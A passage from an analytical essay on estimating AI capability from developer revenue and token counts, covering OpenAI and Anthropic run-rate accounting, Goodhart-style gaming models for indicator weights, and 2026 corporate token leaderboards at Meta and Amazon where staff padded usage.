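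Anthropic's growth would give exactly the original ratio of 15 points per tenfold increase in revenue, since its revenue grew tenfold a year while capability rose 15 points a year. But OpenAI had higher revenue than Anthropic until the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue grew much more slowly. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which company counts as the leading developer.

The forecasters combine revenue with two other methods, one based on the time horizon and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. They give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. The three methods give similar dates, which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, takes as some reason for confidence. However, the forecasters chose the parameters themselves and acknowledge that they may have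 been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, so the agreement is weak evidence for the relation between revenue and capability.

A nowcaster also has to use the equation in reverse, estimating today's capability from today's revenue. An error of 4 points matters little in a forecast of a milestone several years away, but it is larger than a typical quarter's progress.

### What counts as revenue

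Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Less than two weeks later, Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had given investors a figure of almost $50 billion for September (*OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026).

The gap between $50 billion and $70 billion came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure includes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, while OpenAI's excludes them. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, attributes the August figure of $40 billion to the same kind of adjustment. In the formula, the gap is worth 2.2 ECI points, or about seven and a half weeks of progress. A forecaster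 who compared the $70 billion with the $20 billion OpenAI reported at the start of the year would have counted this accounting change as growth.

Anthropic also pays its cloud partners a share of the sales they handle, which Reuters calculated at about 16%. Those sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Subtracting the partners' share would lower revenue by 8%, which corresponds to about half an ECI point. It wouldn't change the growth rate as long as the proportion of sales through partners stayed the same.

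The time period a revenue figure covers matters more. According to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. This gives a recent figure, but one unusually busy month can inflate it.

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a full quarter or year, so it lags the run rate when growth is fast. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, about half its run rate at the end of the year. Confusing the two would cause an error of 4.6 ECI points.

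Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that companies can also annualise bookings, the value of contracts signed, instead of revenue. A customer who signs a contract for $120 million a year but uses only $2 million worth in the first month adds $120 million to a run rate based on bookings and $24 million to one based on use. By Kwok's account, Anthropic's figure is based on use, which is better for a nowcast but can fall quickly. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If all five left, the formula would show a drop of almost 2 points in capability.

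Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, made it possible to check the company's earlier run rates. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, which annualize to $46 billion and $68 billion. Anthropic had announced a run rate of $47 billion in May, and later figures were $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September. The accounts therefore support the run rates well, although auditors normally check only the annual accounts in a prospectus, not the quarterly ones.

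OpenAI faces no such check. It has filed only confidential paperwork and no longer expects to list in 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*.

### Testing the relation

Anthropic said its run rate was $1 billion at the beginning of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $65 billion for the end of July 2026, a sevenfold increase since the end of 2025, which implies about $9.3 billion at that time. Anthropic's filing gives $71 billion for the end of September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. For OpenAI, Reuters gives $6 billion in 2024, $20 billion at the start of 2026 and almost $50 billion in September.

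The highest ECI score was 142.7 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. It was about 154 a year later, 162 at the end of July 2026 and 166 in September. The table applies the formula to each developer's run rate:

| Period | Developer | Run rate | Source of the latest figure | Rise implied by revenue | Actual rise in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | $6bn to $20bn | Reuters | 7.8 | about 11 |
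| 2025 | Anthropic | $1bn to $9.3bn | Calculated from Bloomberg's figure | 14.5 | about 11 |
| January to July 2026 | Anthropic | $9.3bn to $65bn | Bloomberg | 12.7 | about 8 |
| January to September 2026 | Anthropic | $9.3bn to $71bn | Anthropic's filing | 13.2 | about 12 |
| January to September 2026 | OpenAI | $20bn to almost $50bn | Person familiar with OpenAI's statement to investors | 6.0 | about 12 |
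| January to September 2026 | OpenAI | $20bn to nearly $70bn | Unnamed sources, using a different accounting method | 8.2 | about 12 |

No single coefficient relating revenue to capability can fit both OpenAI and Anthropic. From the end of 2024 to September 2026, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponded to about 25 ECI points for OpenAI and 13 for Anthropic, so a shared coefficient gives estimates that are too low for OpenAI and too high for Anthropic.

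The obvious reason is market share. Any developer can raise the ECI record, but a company's revenue also depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the AI market as a whole, and OpenAI's grew more slowly.

This changed in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose by only 9% between the end of July and the end of September, which implies a 0.6-point rise in the record. The record actually rose by 4 points, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $27 billion in the second quarter ($6.7 billion for the quarter) to almost $50 billion in September. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter to its models' quality relative to competitors', though he also mentions claims that usage is seasonally low in those months. A forecaster looking only at Anthropic's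 revenue would have concluded that AI progress had nearly stopped.

Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of revenue shifting from one to the other. Their combined run rate rose from $7 billion at the end of 2024 to about $29 billion a year later and $121 billion in September 2026. The ECI gain per tenfold rise in combined revenue was about 18 points in 2025 and 19.5 in the first nine months of 2026. Both figures are within the range implied by the AI Futures Project's slower growth assumption and above its historical estimate of 15.

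This is more encouraging, but any two series that grow steadily will have a roughly constant ratio. Combined revenue and the ECI both rose faster in 2026 than in 2025, which is the kind of evidence a nowcaster needs, but this is a single comparison, and measurement error in the index is large enough to explain its faster rise. The revenue total also mixes Anthropic's gross figures with OpenAI's narrower ones.

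A straight line of 15 points a year is hard to beat as a predictor. It predicts a rise of 8.75 points for the first seven months of 2026 and 11.25 for the first nine, both within a point of the actual rise. In 2025 it overshot by nearly 4 points, a slightly larger error than that of either company's revenue. The errors in the table are typically about 4 points, the same as for the illustrative indicator in the earlier worked example, so the gain would again be about 0.2.

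### Capacity and pricing

A shortage of chips limits revenue as well as token counts, so a better model may bring in little extra revenue until more capacity arrives. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. This suggests that Anthropic was willing to pay heavily to avoid running short of compute.

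Over a longer period, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute costs. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was about 13 times its level in the same period of 2025, while compute and infrastructure expenses were 4.3 times as high. Each dollar of compute therefore brought in about three times as much revenue. Part of this increase may have come from using a larger share of chips to serve customers, running models more efficiently or charging higher margins. Even if none of the threefold increase reflected better models, it would still add about 7 points to the formula's estimate of progress over the year.

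Price cuts, by contrast, can make the formula understate progress, because they can raise usage without raising revenue much. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its method leaves out inference margins and the share of compute used to serve customers. It also accepts that the relation might not be exponential even if both stayed constant.

### Adoption without better models

A broader objection is that revenue mainly measures how widely companies have adopted AI and how hard developers are selling it. Even if developers released no better models for a year, revenue could keep rising as existing customers gave more of their staff access to AI and sales teams signed up new customers. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, compares AI revenue with the early growth of companies like Tesla. If Tesla's growth in its best years continued indefinitely,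 the company would eventually take over the world economy. Future AI revenue depends on how the technology develops, so a revenue chart alone can't show how far the technology will advance.

The AI Futures Project allows for these problems in its assumptions. It ties revenue to capability instead of time, assumes slower growth than in the past, and gives more weight to coding uplift. These adjustments are reasonable for a long-range forecast with wide uncertainty, but they are judgements, and a nowcaster can't use them to work out how much of last quarter's revenue growth came from better models.

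Anthropic's accounts offer some evidence that sales effort isn't the main explanation. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue over the previous twelve months had grown 13-fold. If the retention figure covers all customers, those older customers provided roughly 70% of revenue, so most of the growth didn't depend on finding new ones. They may have spent more because Claude could do more of their work, or because more of their employees had started using it.

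Some customers also buy model outputs for reasons other than ordinary work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, and adds that these customers probably include other AI developers training on Claude's responses. This changes the formula's result by at most half a point, and a rival's willingness to pay for Claude's answers is a sign that they are good.

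A forecaster trying to separate adoption from capability could compare revenue growth just after a release with growth between releases. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October 2026, from $71 billion to $81 billion, after it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. It had grown about 4.5% a month in August and September. Adoption alone would not obviously produce such a sudden change, although a new sales contract or a seasonal recovery might. Even if the new model caused all of the increase, Anthropic may have won customers back from OpenAI, so the forecaster would also need OpenAI's October revenue, measured the same way.

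## What theory predicts once the measured firms respond

The estimates so far assume that firms report their sales, token counts and revenue honestly, and that they would behave the same way if nobody were watching. Both assumptions weaken once investors, regulators or forecasters act on the figures. Economists and social scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Their three best-known arguments, by Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell, are easy to confuse but describe different failures.

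### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Charles Goodhart's remark came out of monetary policy. Central banks had begun to guide policy by the growth of the money supply, which had moved fairly regularly with the rest of the economy, and the relationships then broke down. The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reprints an account in which Goodhart says that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have explained some deterioration. He found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. He therefore joked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

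Goodhart's comparison suggests a way to test for gaming of AI indicators. A change in technology, such as the arrival of reasoning models, could make any indicator of capability less reliable, including those nobody acts on. If the indicators that investors and regulators rely on deteriorate much more than the others, gaming becomes a more likely explanation. The test isn't conclusive, because people tend to adopt an indicator just after it has performed unusually well, so some decline would follow even without gaming.

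Lucas (1976) argues in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the coefficients in an economic model summarise decisions people made under past policies. When policy changes, people decide differently, so the coefficients change too, even if nobody deceives anyone.

One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the prices of their own products but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, they attribute part of the increase to stronger demand for their own products and produce more. In past data, output therefore rises with inflation. But if a government keeps inflation permanently higher to exploit this, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal.

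Something similar would happen if a government taxed large training runs. Developers would put more effort into better algorithms and smaller models, so each unit of compute would produce more capability. A forecaster who kept using the old relation between compute and capability would underestimate progress, even if every published figure were accurate.

Lucas was less worried about short-term forecasts, for which he thought his conclusion had "only occasional significance". Forecasters can let their coefficients drift, as with the Kalman filter described earlier, and behaviour usually adapts slowly. The exceptions are sudden policy changes. A temporary income tax, for example, immediately changes how much people spend out of their after-tax income. For AI, forecasts would be riskiest in the quarters just after a new export ban or licensing rule.

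In a 1970s essay, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald T. Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and that the indicator will also distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. His evidence, which he called mostly anecdotal, included a comparison of Chicago's vote counts and census. People trusted the census more, even though the votes had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

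His example of a distorted activity comes from police departments that were judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed. Padding token counts could also do damage, because pointless requests take up chips that a developer could otherwise have used for experiments or paying customers.

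### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. The regressional variant arises because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest reading also selects for errors that inflate it. If a forecaster picks the developer with the fastest token growth, some of that growth is probably due to chance, such as one large new customer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. The Kalman update does this by moving the nowcast only partway towards the reading.

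But the correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest measurements go with lower values of the goal. Token counts may be vulnerable to this. A single app, Cline, once produced nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic, and a fault that made its agents repeat their work could produce an extreme reading.

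In the extremal variant, pressure pushes the proxy outside the range where it tracked the goal. Longer reasoning has often produced better answers, but a developer that multiplied its reasoning tokens far beyond past levels might gain very little. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy without raising the goal, because the proxy does not by itself cause the goal. A government that bought 100,000 H100s would have more compute, but without researchers who know how to train frontier models, its capability might not change.

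Only the adversarial variant involves gaming. A developer could, for example, send its internal tests through its public API and include them in its count of customers' tokens. The other variants can produce a structural break even when developers report every figure honestly.

### Who would distort which figure

Incentives differ between firms and change over time, so the direction of the distortion isn't always the same. The table lists plausible cases, based on who would benefit.

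| Who | When | Figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before a funding round or share sale | Run rate, token totals | Up |
| Developer or partner app | When a router's ranking attracts customers | Router traffic | Up |
| Chip maker | Near the end of a quarter | Chip sales | Up |
| Developer | Near a legal threshold | Training compute, revenue | Down |
| Buyer evading export controls | At any time | Chip holdings | Down |
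| Customer's staff | When managers reward AI use | Tokens, API revenue | Up |
| Firm hosting open models | When it bills by the token | Tokens | Up |

Some of these methods are legal and fairly cheap. Suppose a developer calculates its run rate by multiplying 28 days of sales by 13, as Anthropic does for usage-based sales. If it persuaded customers to bring forward $200 million of purchases, its run rate would rise by $2.6 billion. That would add 3.7% to a run rate of $71 billion, equivalent to about a quarter of an ECI point if a tenfold increase in revenue corresponds to 15 points. The next month's figure would be correspondingly lower.

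Some people would pad the figures without thinking about forecasters. An engineer whose manager ranks staff by AI use can leave an agent running on a useless task to impress him, which also raises the developer's token count and revenue. A hosting company can earn more by letting a model give longer answers. A forecaster can't discourage this padding by paying less attention to the figures.

A developer may also have reasons to overstate its revenue to investors and understate its compute to a regulator in the same quarter. If it did both, its reported revenue per unit of compute would rise implausibly. But a large rise can also have legitimate causes, such as the efficiency gains or higher margins that may explain Anthropic's threefold increase.

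### How much weight a padded figure deserves

Suppose a developer benefits when the nowcast rises. If the analyst gives its figure a weight of w, padding the figure by b points raises the nowcast by w·b. Padding also has a cost, such as discounts, wasted chips or legal risk, and each additional point costs more than the last. If the total cost is b²/(2g), the developer's net benefit is w·b − b²/(2g), which is highest at

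b = w·g

Here g is large for a developer that can pad cheaply or has a lot to gain. Doubling the weight doubles the padding.

If every developer had the same g and the analyst knew it, padding would not make the nowcast less accurate. With g = 15 and w = 0.2, each developer would pad by 3 points and the analyst would subtract 3. Developers would still have to pad, because one that didn't would look 3 points worse than it was.

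In practice g varies, and the analyst can subtract only the average. Let T be the variance of g. Padding then leaves extra noise with a variance of w²T in the reading. The nowcast multiplies the reading by w, so this contributes w⁴T to its own error variance. With the earlier prior variance of 4 and indicator error variance of 16, the total is

4(1 − w)² + 16w² + T·w⁴

If T = 400 and the weight is 0.2, padding has a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the indicator's ordinary error. This is heavy gaming, since 4 points corresponds to overstating revenue by about 85%.

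| Situation | Weight | Error variance of the nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst doesn't use the indicator | 0 | 4.00 |
| No gaming | 0.200 | 3.20 |
| Gaming that the analyst ignores | 0.200 | 3.84 |
| Gaming that the analyst reacts to | 0.142 | 3.43 |
| Gaming with a weight fixed in advance | 0.124 | 3.41 |

An analyst who reacts to gaming treats the padding as ordinary noise and uses the Kalman formula, w = 4/(4 + 16 + 400w²). The weight must be consistent with the padding it causes, which gives about 0.142. An analyst who can commit to a weight in advance also considers that a lower weight reduces padding. Minimising the whole expression then gives about 0.124.

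Going below 0.142 helps because 0.142 is already the best weight for the data that developers produce in response to it, so a slightly lower weight uses those data almost as well. The lower weight also reduces padding, and that gain outweighs the small loss in efficiency.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove the general version of this result. Their model has the same kind of padding but no measurement error, so without gaming the right weight would be 1. In their numerical example, the weight falls to 0.68 if the user of the data keeps adjusting to gaming and to 0.59 if the user commits to a weight in advance. They also show that the loss of information comes from differences in how much people game, as in the example above. When gaming is unrelated to the quality being measured, the weight committed to in advance is at least 79% of the weight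 under continual adjustment, with or without measurement error.

In the AI example, commitment reduces the error variance by only 0.02, compared with 0.41 from simply noticing the gaming. Commitment is also hard to maintain, because once developers have padded in response to a weight of 0.124, the best weight for the resulting data is 0.153. The analyst will be tempted to switch to that weight, and developers who expect this will pad more.

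In the model, the indicator is less useful if struggling developers pad the most, which seems plausible because they have the most bad news to hide. With a correlation of −0.5 between g and the true deviation from the prior, the best committed weight falls to about 0.067 and the error variance rises to 3.73, so the indicator loses more than half of its remaining value.

All of this assumes that developers care how much weight an analyst gives their figures, but capability forecasters are usually a minor part of the audience for a revenue figure. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that adding an audience can make the same data less informative for people who already use it. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their ability to game the measure and less about what they would have done otherwise. A run rate published just before a share sale may therefore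 reveal a lot about how much the developer needs the money.

If investors cause the padding and the forecaster has no influence on it, committing to a lower weight doesn't help the forecaster, who can only treat the padding as more noise. If the padding has a standard deviation of 4 points whatever the forecaster does, the best weight is 0.111 and the error variance is 3.56. Investors probably wouldn't commit to a lower weight either. Frankel and Kartik point out that when many banks compete, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data only puts itself at a disadvantage.

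### Constant and changing padding

Padding does less damage to growth rates as long as it stays constant. A developer that always overstates its revenue by 40% reports 1.4 times the true figure in both quarters, so the factor cancels and the reported growth is correct. If the padding starts this quarter, reported revenue is 1.4 times what honest growth would have produced. At 15 points per tenfold increase, the reading is too high by

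15 · log10(1.4) = 2.2 points

With a gain of 0.2, the nowcast moves by 0.44 points, or about eleven days of progress. If the padding then stays at 40%, it adds nothing more to growth. When the padding stops, reported revenue is 29% lower than honest growth from the padded level would have produced, and the forecaster sees a slowdown that isn't real.

To exaggerate its growth by the same amount every quarter, a developer would have to keep adding to the padding, and after a year it would report 3.8 times its true revenue. That gap would be hard to hide from suppliers, tax authorities and auditors. Gradual padding is harder to catch. If the 40% builds up evenly over a year, it raises each quarter's reading by only 0.55 points, which is small compared with the indicator's ordinary error.

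Using growth rates reduces the distortion from long-standing habits, such as customers' staff making a fixed share of useless requests. Growth rates can still mislead forecasters when incentives change, for example when a developer prepares to sell shares or many employers start rewarding AI use at the same time.

### When forecasts change the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for predictions that affect what they predict. Its example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower who seems likely to default, when the high rate itself makes default more likely. In the framework, the data depend on the rule that produces the predictions. A rule is stable if it is the best one for the data it generates, and optimal if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the data it generates. In the padding model, 0.142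 is the stable weight and 0.124 is the optimal one.

Analysts who regularly re-estimate their models may reach the stable weight without knowing anything about gaming. If they start with a weight of 0.2, they find a lot of padding and reduce the weight to 0.111. Developers then pad less, so the next estimate rises to 0.160. The following estimates are 0.132 and 0.148, and the weight slowly settles near 0.142.

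Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never settle. In the padding model, it doesn't converge when T is above 2,000. At T = 4,000, the analyst eventually alternates between weights of about 0.03 and 0.17, always reacting to the previous round of padding. The relation between revenue and capability would look unstable even though it hadn't changed.

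Smaller adjustments would fix this. If the analyst moves only halfway to each new estimate, the weight settles even with heavy gaming. More generally, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that no-regret algorithms always reach a stable outcome if they can randomise between rules, however the population responds. The average error of these algorithms over time approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps explain why gradual methods such as gradient descent avoid runaway feedback. A stable outcome can still be worse than the optimal one.

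A nowcast could also affect capability itself. If a high estimate attracts investment that pays for chips, later models may be better than they would have been. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes, so a good record would be weaker evidence of skill. This is a minor concern for a nowcast of the current quarter, since it can take most of a year to get from chips to a released model, but it matters more for long-range forecasts.

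### Legal thresholds

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the use of a rule that sorts people into two groups as a game. One player publishes the rule, and the other then spends money or effort to change its own recorded features. Perdomo and colleagues treat this game as a special case of performative prediction. The game fits a law that places duties on developers whose compute exceeds a threshold.

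Suppose the threshold is 100 units of compute and every developer can hide up to 20 and finds it worthwhile. Developers with up to 120 units then escape the law. If the regulator lowers the published threshold to 80, developers with more than 100 units can no longer get under it. Every developer ends up in the right group, but those with between 80 and 100 units now have to hide compute to avoid duties not meant for them. As with padding, the lasting problem is that developers differ. If some can hide 40 units and others none, no threshold sorts everyone correctly.

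Thresholds mostly distort the figures of developers close to them. A developer with 300 units has no reason to claim only 290. If the leading developers are far above the threshold, a nowcast of the frontier loses little accuracy, although it may underestimate how close the others are. A threshold near the frontier would be much worse, because it would distort the figures of the few firms that matter most for the nowcast.

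### What the remedies cost

Lowering the weight is the simplest remedy, and it limits the damage. In the main example, an ungamed indicator reduces the error variance by 0.80, while a gamed indicator with the best committed weight still reduces it by 0.59. The analyst has to know roughly how large T is, though, and there are no good data on that for AI.

Using several indicators can help more. Suppose the analyst has two indicators like the one above, with independent errors, and developers have to pad each one separately. If the padding is also independent, the best committed weights give an error variance of 2.93, compared with 3.41 for one indicator. If a single act raises both figures, the variance is 3.27. Supplier finance could do this by raising both cloud revenue and chip sales. Campbell assumed that multiple indicators would reduce corruption, but he noted that another researcher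 doubted it. Frankel and Kartik's results suggest giving more weight to figures that are harder to manipulate.

An analyst could also keep the weights secret. In the padding model, hiding a single weight achieves little, because developers pad according to the weight they expect. Choosing the weight at random between 0.024 and 0.224 keeps the average at 0.124 but raises the error variance from 3.41 to 3.67. Secrecy is more useful when developers can't tell which of several figures to pad. *Manipulative consumers* (Richter and Roketskiy, 2023) describes a result by Ball in which an intermediary randomises the data behind a score, which makes it harder to identify what to manipulate.

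But outsiders can't check a nowcast with secret weights, and a low weight discourages padding only if developers know about it. Lucas's argument also favours openness, since he concluded that policymakers who want to predict how people will respond have to take them into their confidence.

Audits make padding riskier. If they halve the amount that developers pad at a given weight, T falls from 400 to 100 and the error variance falls from 3.41 to 3.30, about halfway back to the result without gaming. Campbell describes a case in Texarkana, where schools paid teaching contractors according to pupils' test gains. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

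An auditor can confirm that a customer paid for a billion tokens, but will find it much harder to tell whether the customer needed them. Strict audits may also reduce the amount of data available. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) models a designer who chooses what information an agent will privately observe, an agent who can misreport it at a cost, and a principal who can audit the report. In the model, discouraging false reports often conflicts with motivating people to produce informative data. Developers publish their token totals voluntarily, so they could respond to an audit requirement by publishing nothing.

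Forecasters can also choose figures that are expensive to fake, such as data-centre construction visible from space. In the padding model, doubling the cost of padding halves the amount of padding and divides T by four. But these figures are often less closely related to capability. An ungamed indicator with an error variance of 64 gives a nowcast variance of 3.76, worse than the 3.41 from the heavily gamed revenue figure. Even if developers padded by the same amount whatever the forecaster did, revenue would remain the better indicator until the standard deviation of the padding reached about 7 points, equivalent to almost tripling reported revenue.

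## Usage and compute counts in AI after they became targets

The padding model requires an estimate of how strongly people distort a figure once something depends on it. There are now some real cases in AI. In early 2026, several large companies ranked their staff by token use, and model developers were competing for places in OpenRouter's public ranking. Governments had already written limits on chips and training runs into law. None of these was a designed experiment, and most lack a good comparison group, but each shows how people responded to a number that a forecaster might also want to use.

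### Token leaderboards inside firms

A Meta employee ranked colleagues by the number of tokens they used and posted the ranking on the company's intranet as "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. *Meta Employees Vie for AI ‘Token Legend’ Status* (The Information, April 6, 2026) is the original account and the source of most later figures. Gergely quotes it at length in *The Pulse*. The ranking drew on company data for more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250. Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

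The employee took the board down two days after the story came out, because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta said it hadn't asked for the removal. Meta kept a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers.

Some of those tokens were certainly padding. Munis reports that employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the board produced throwaway work, which colleagues could see from their prompts. But nobody has published how many of the tokens were useful, and the board wasn't the only reason to use more AI. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, was praising an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the records of this activity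 to train its own coding model. If so, a task that was useless to the employee may still have had some value to Meta.

The token total is uncertain. The Information later put it at more than 60 trillion, while The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* gives 73.7 trillion for just over 30 days. The two figures may cover different periods. It is also unclear how the tokens were split between Claude and other models.

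*Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* (Financial Times, May 2026) reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun to track tokens on internal leaderboards. Employees said that colleagues were giving unnecessary tasks to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for running agents. Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not count in performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching the numbers anyway. The article describes this behaviour but gives no usage volumes.

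The 80% target alone gives little reason to waste tokens, since one short request a week meets it. The leaderboard, called Kirorank, rewarded volume. Employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking, including one who did so after managers complained that the employee used AI too little. Amazon dropped the board in late May. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, told employees that inflated token use had cost the company money. Amazon described the board as an unofficial project by a group of staff and now measures "normalised deployments", meaning how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

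Fear of looking idle seems to have motivated engineers at least as much as the wish to win. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking a model questions the documentation already answered and having it build features nobody intended to use. At Salesforce, a widget showed each engineer a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average.

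This last habit is a problem for forecasters because, unlike constant padding, it distorts growth rates. If everyone aims for 5% above last month's average, the average rises 5% every month and reaches 1.8 times its starting level after a year, even if the work doesn't change.

Shopify had a leaderboard earlier, in 2025, and seems to have had less trouble. It renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, cut off access when someone's daily spending jumped, and had its head of engineering ask the heaviest users what they were building. But this is the company's own account, and staff couldn't use up tokens as easily in 2025 because agents were weaker.

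### From leaderboards to budgets

Companies reversed course within a few months. On June 12, The Information reported that a Meta memo had announced limits on staff token use, weeks after the company had urged employees to adopt AI tools. According to The Decoder, the memo warned that internal use alone was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026, and Meta planned to introduce token budgets in 2027. Bosworth, who had said there should be no limit, told staff that token use alone did not measure impact. By late July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) described a general retreat from the practice as companies received the bills. It also reported that tokenmaxxing had boosted revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

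How much it boosted revenue is disputed. For *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) interviewed people at more than 50 companies and concluded that the stories about Meta and Uber were unrepresentative. Most employees they heard about stayed far below their spending caps. They estimate that Meta provided only 3–5% of Anthropic's business. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells estimates of AI revenue to investors, and they don't explain in the published article how they reached this one. But their account fits the spending data they cite from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. Ramp's median customer spent $136 per employee a year on AI, compared with almost $90,000 at the 99th percentile.

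The retreat gives a weak test of how much padding mattered. If padding had been a large part of Anthropic's sales, growth should have slowed once the boards closed in April and May. But Anthropic's run rate rose from $30 billion in early April to $65 billion at the end of July, or about 22% a month. Token budgets may have contributed to the slowdown in August and September, but their effect can't be separated from other possible causes using company-wide totals.

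A better test would use account data from Anthropic to compare the change in Meta's token use from the 30 days before April 8 to the 30 days after with the change at similar companies that never had a leaderboard. If the useless work stopped when the leaderboard did, the difference between the two changes would be a fair estimate of the padding. If employees kept padding their use for their managers, the estimate would be too low.

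### How far padding could move the totals

Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens, about 73% of OpenRouter's monthly volume. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 39.9 trillion tokens, or 52% of the traffic, to Chinese developers over the four weeks to mid-April 2026. That implies a total of about 77 trillion, or 82 trillion for a 30-day month. Coinlive reports a similar rate, with 20.6 trillion tokens for the week of April 13 to 19.

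There is no sign that Meta's tokens went through OpenRouter. If they had, and half were padding, the extra 30 trillion would have raised OpenRouter's count by 37%. If each doubling of tokens corresponds to 3.4 points on the ECI, as in the earlier comparison, the implied capability estimate would have been 1.5 points too high, which is more than a month of progress.

Meta's padding was tiny compared with the world's total token use. Borri and colleagues put that total at 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month, so Meta's entire use was about 1% of it. If half of that was padding, the padding made up about 0.5% of the total. Ten companies with as much padding would have raised the total by about 4–6%, which corresponds to a quarter of an ECI point or less, and to about a week's growth at OpenRouter's long-run rate.

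Dollar estimates depend heavily on the price used. Gergely values Meta's month of usage at $900 million at Anthropic's public API prices, or about $15 per million tokens. Codesota's average for Anthropic's models on OpenRouter is $7.95, which would give $480 million. Meta probably paid neither amount. At $900 million a month, Meta alone would have provided over a third of Anthropic's $30 billion run rate. Huang and colleagues' figure of 3–5% of that run rate comes to $75 million to $125 million a month, and Gergely suggests a discounted bill of $100 million or more.

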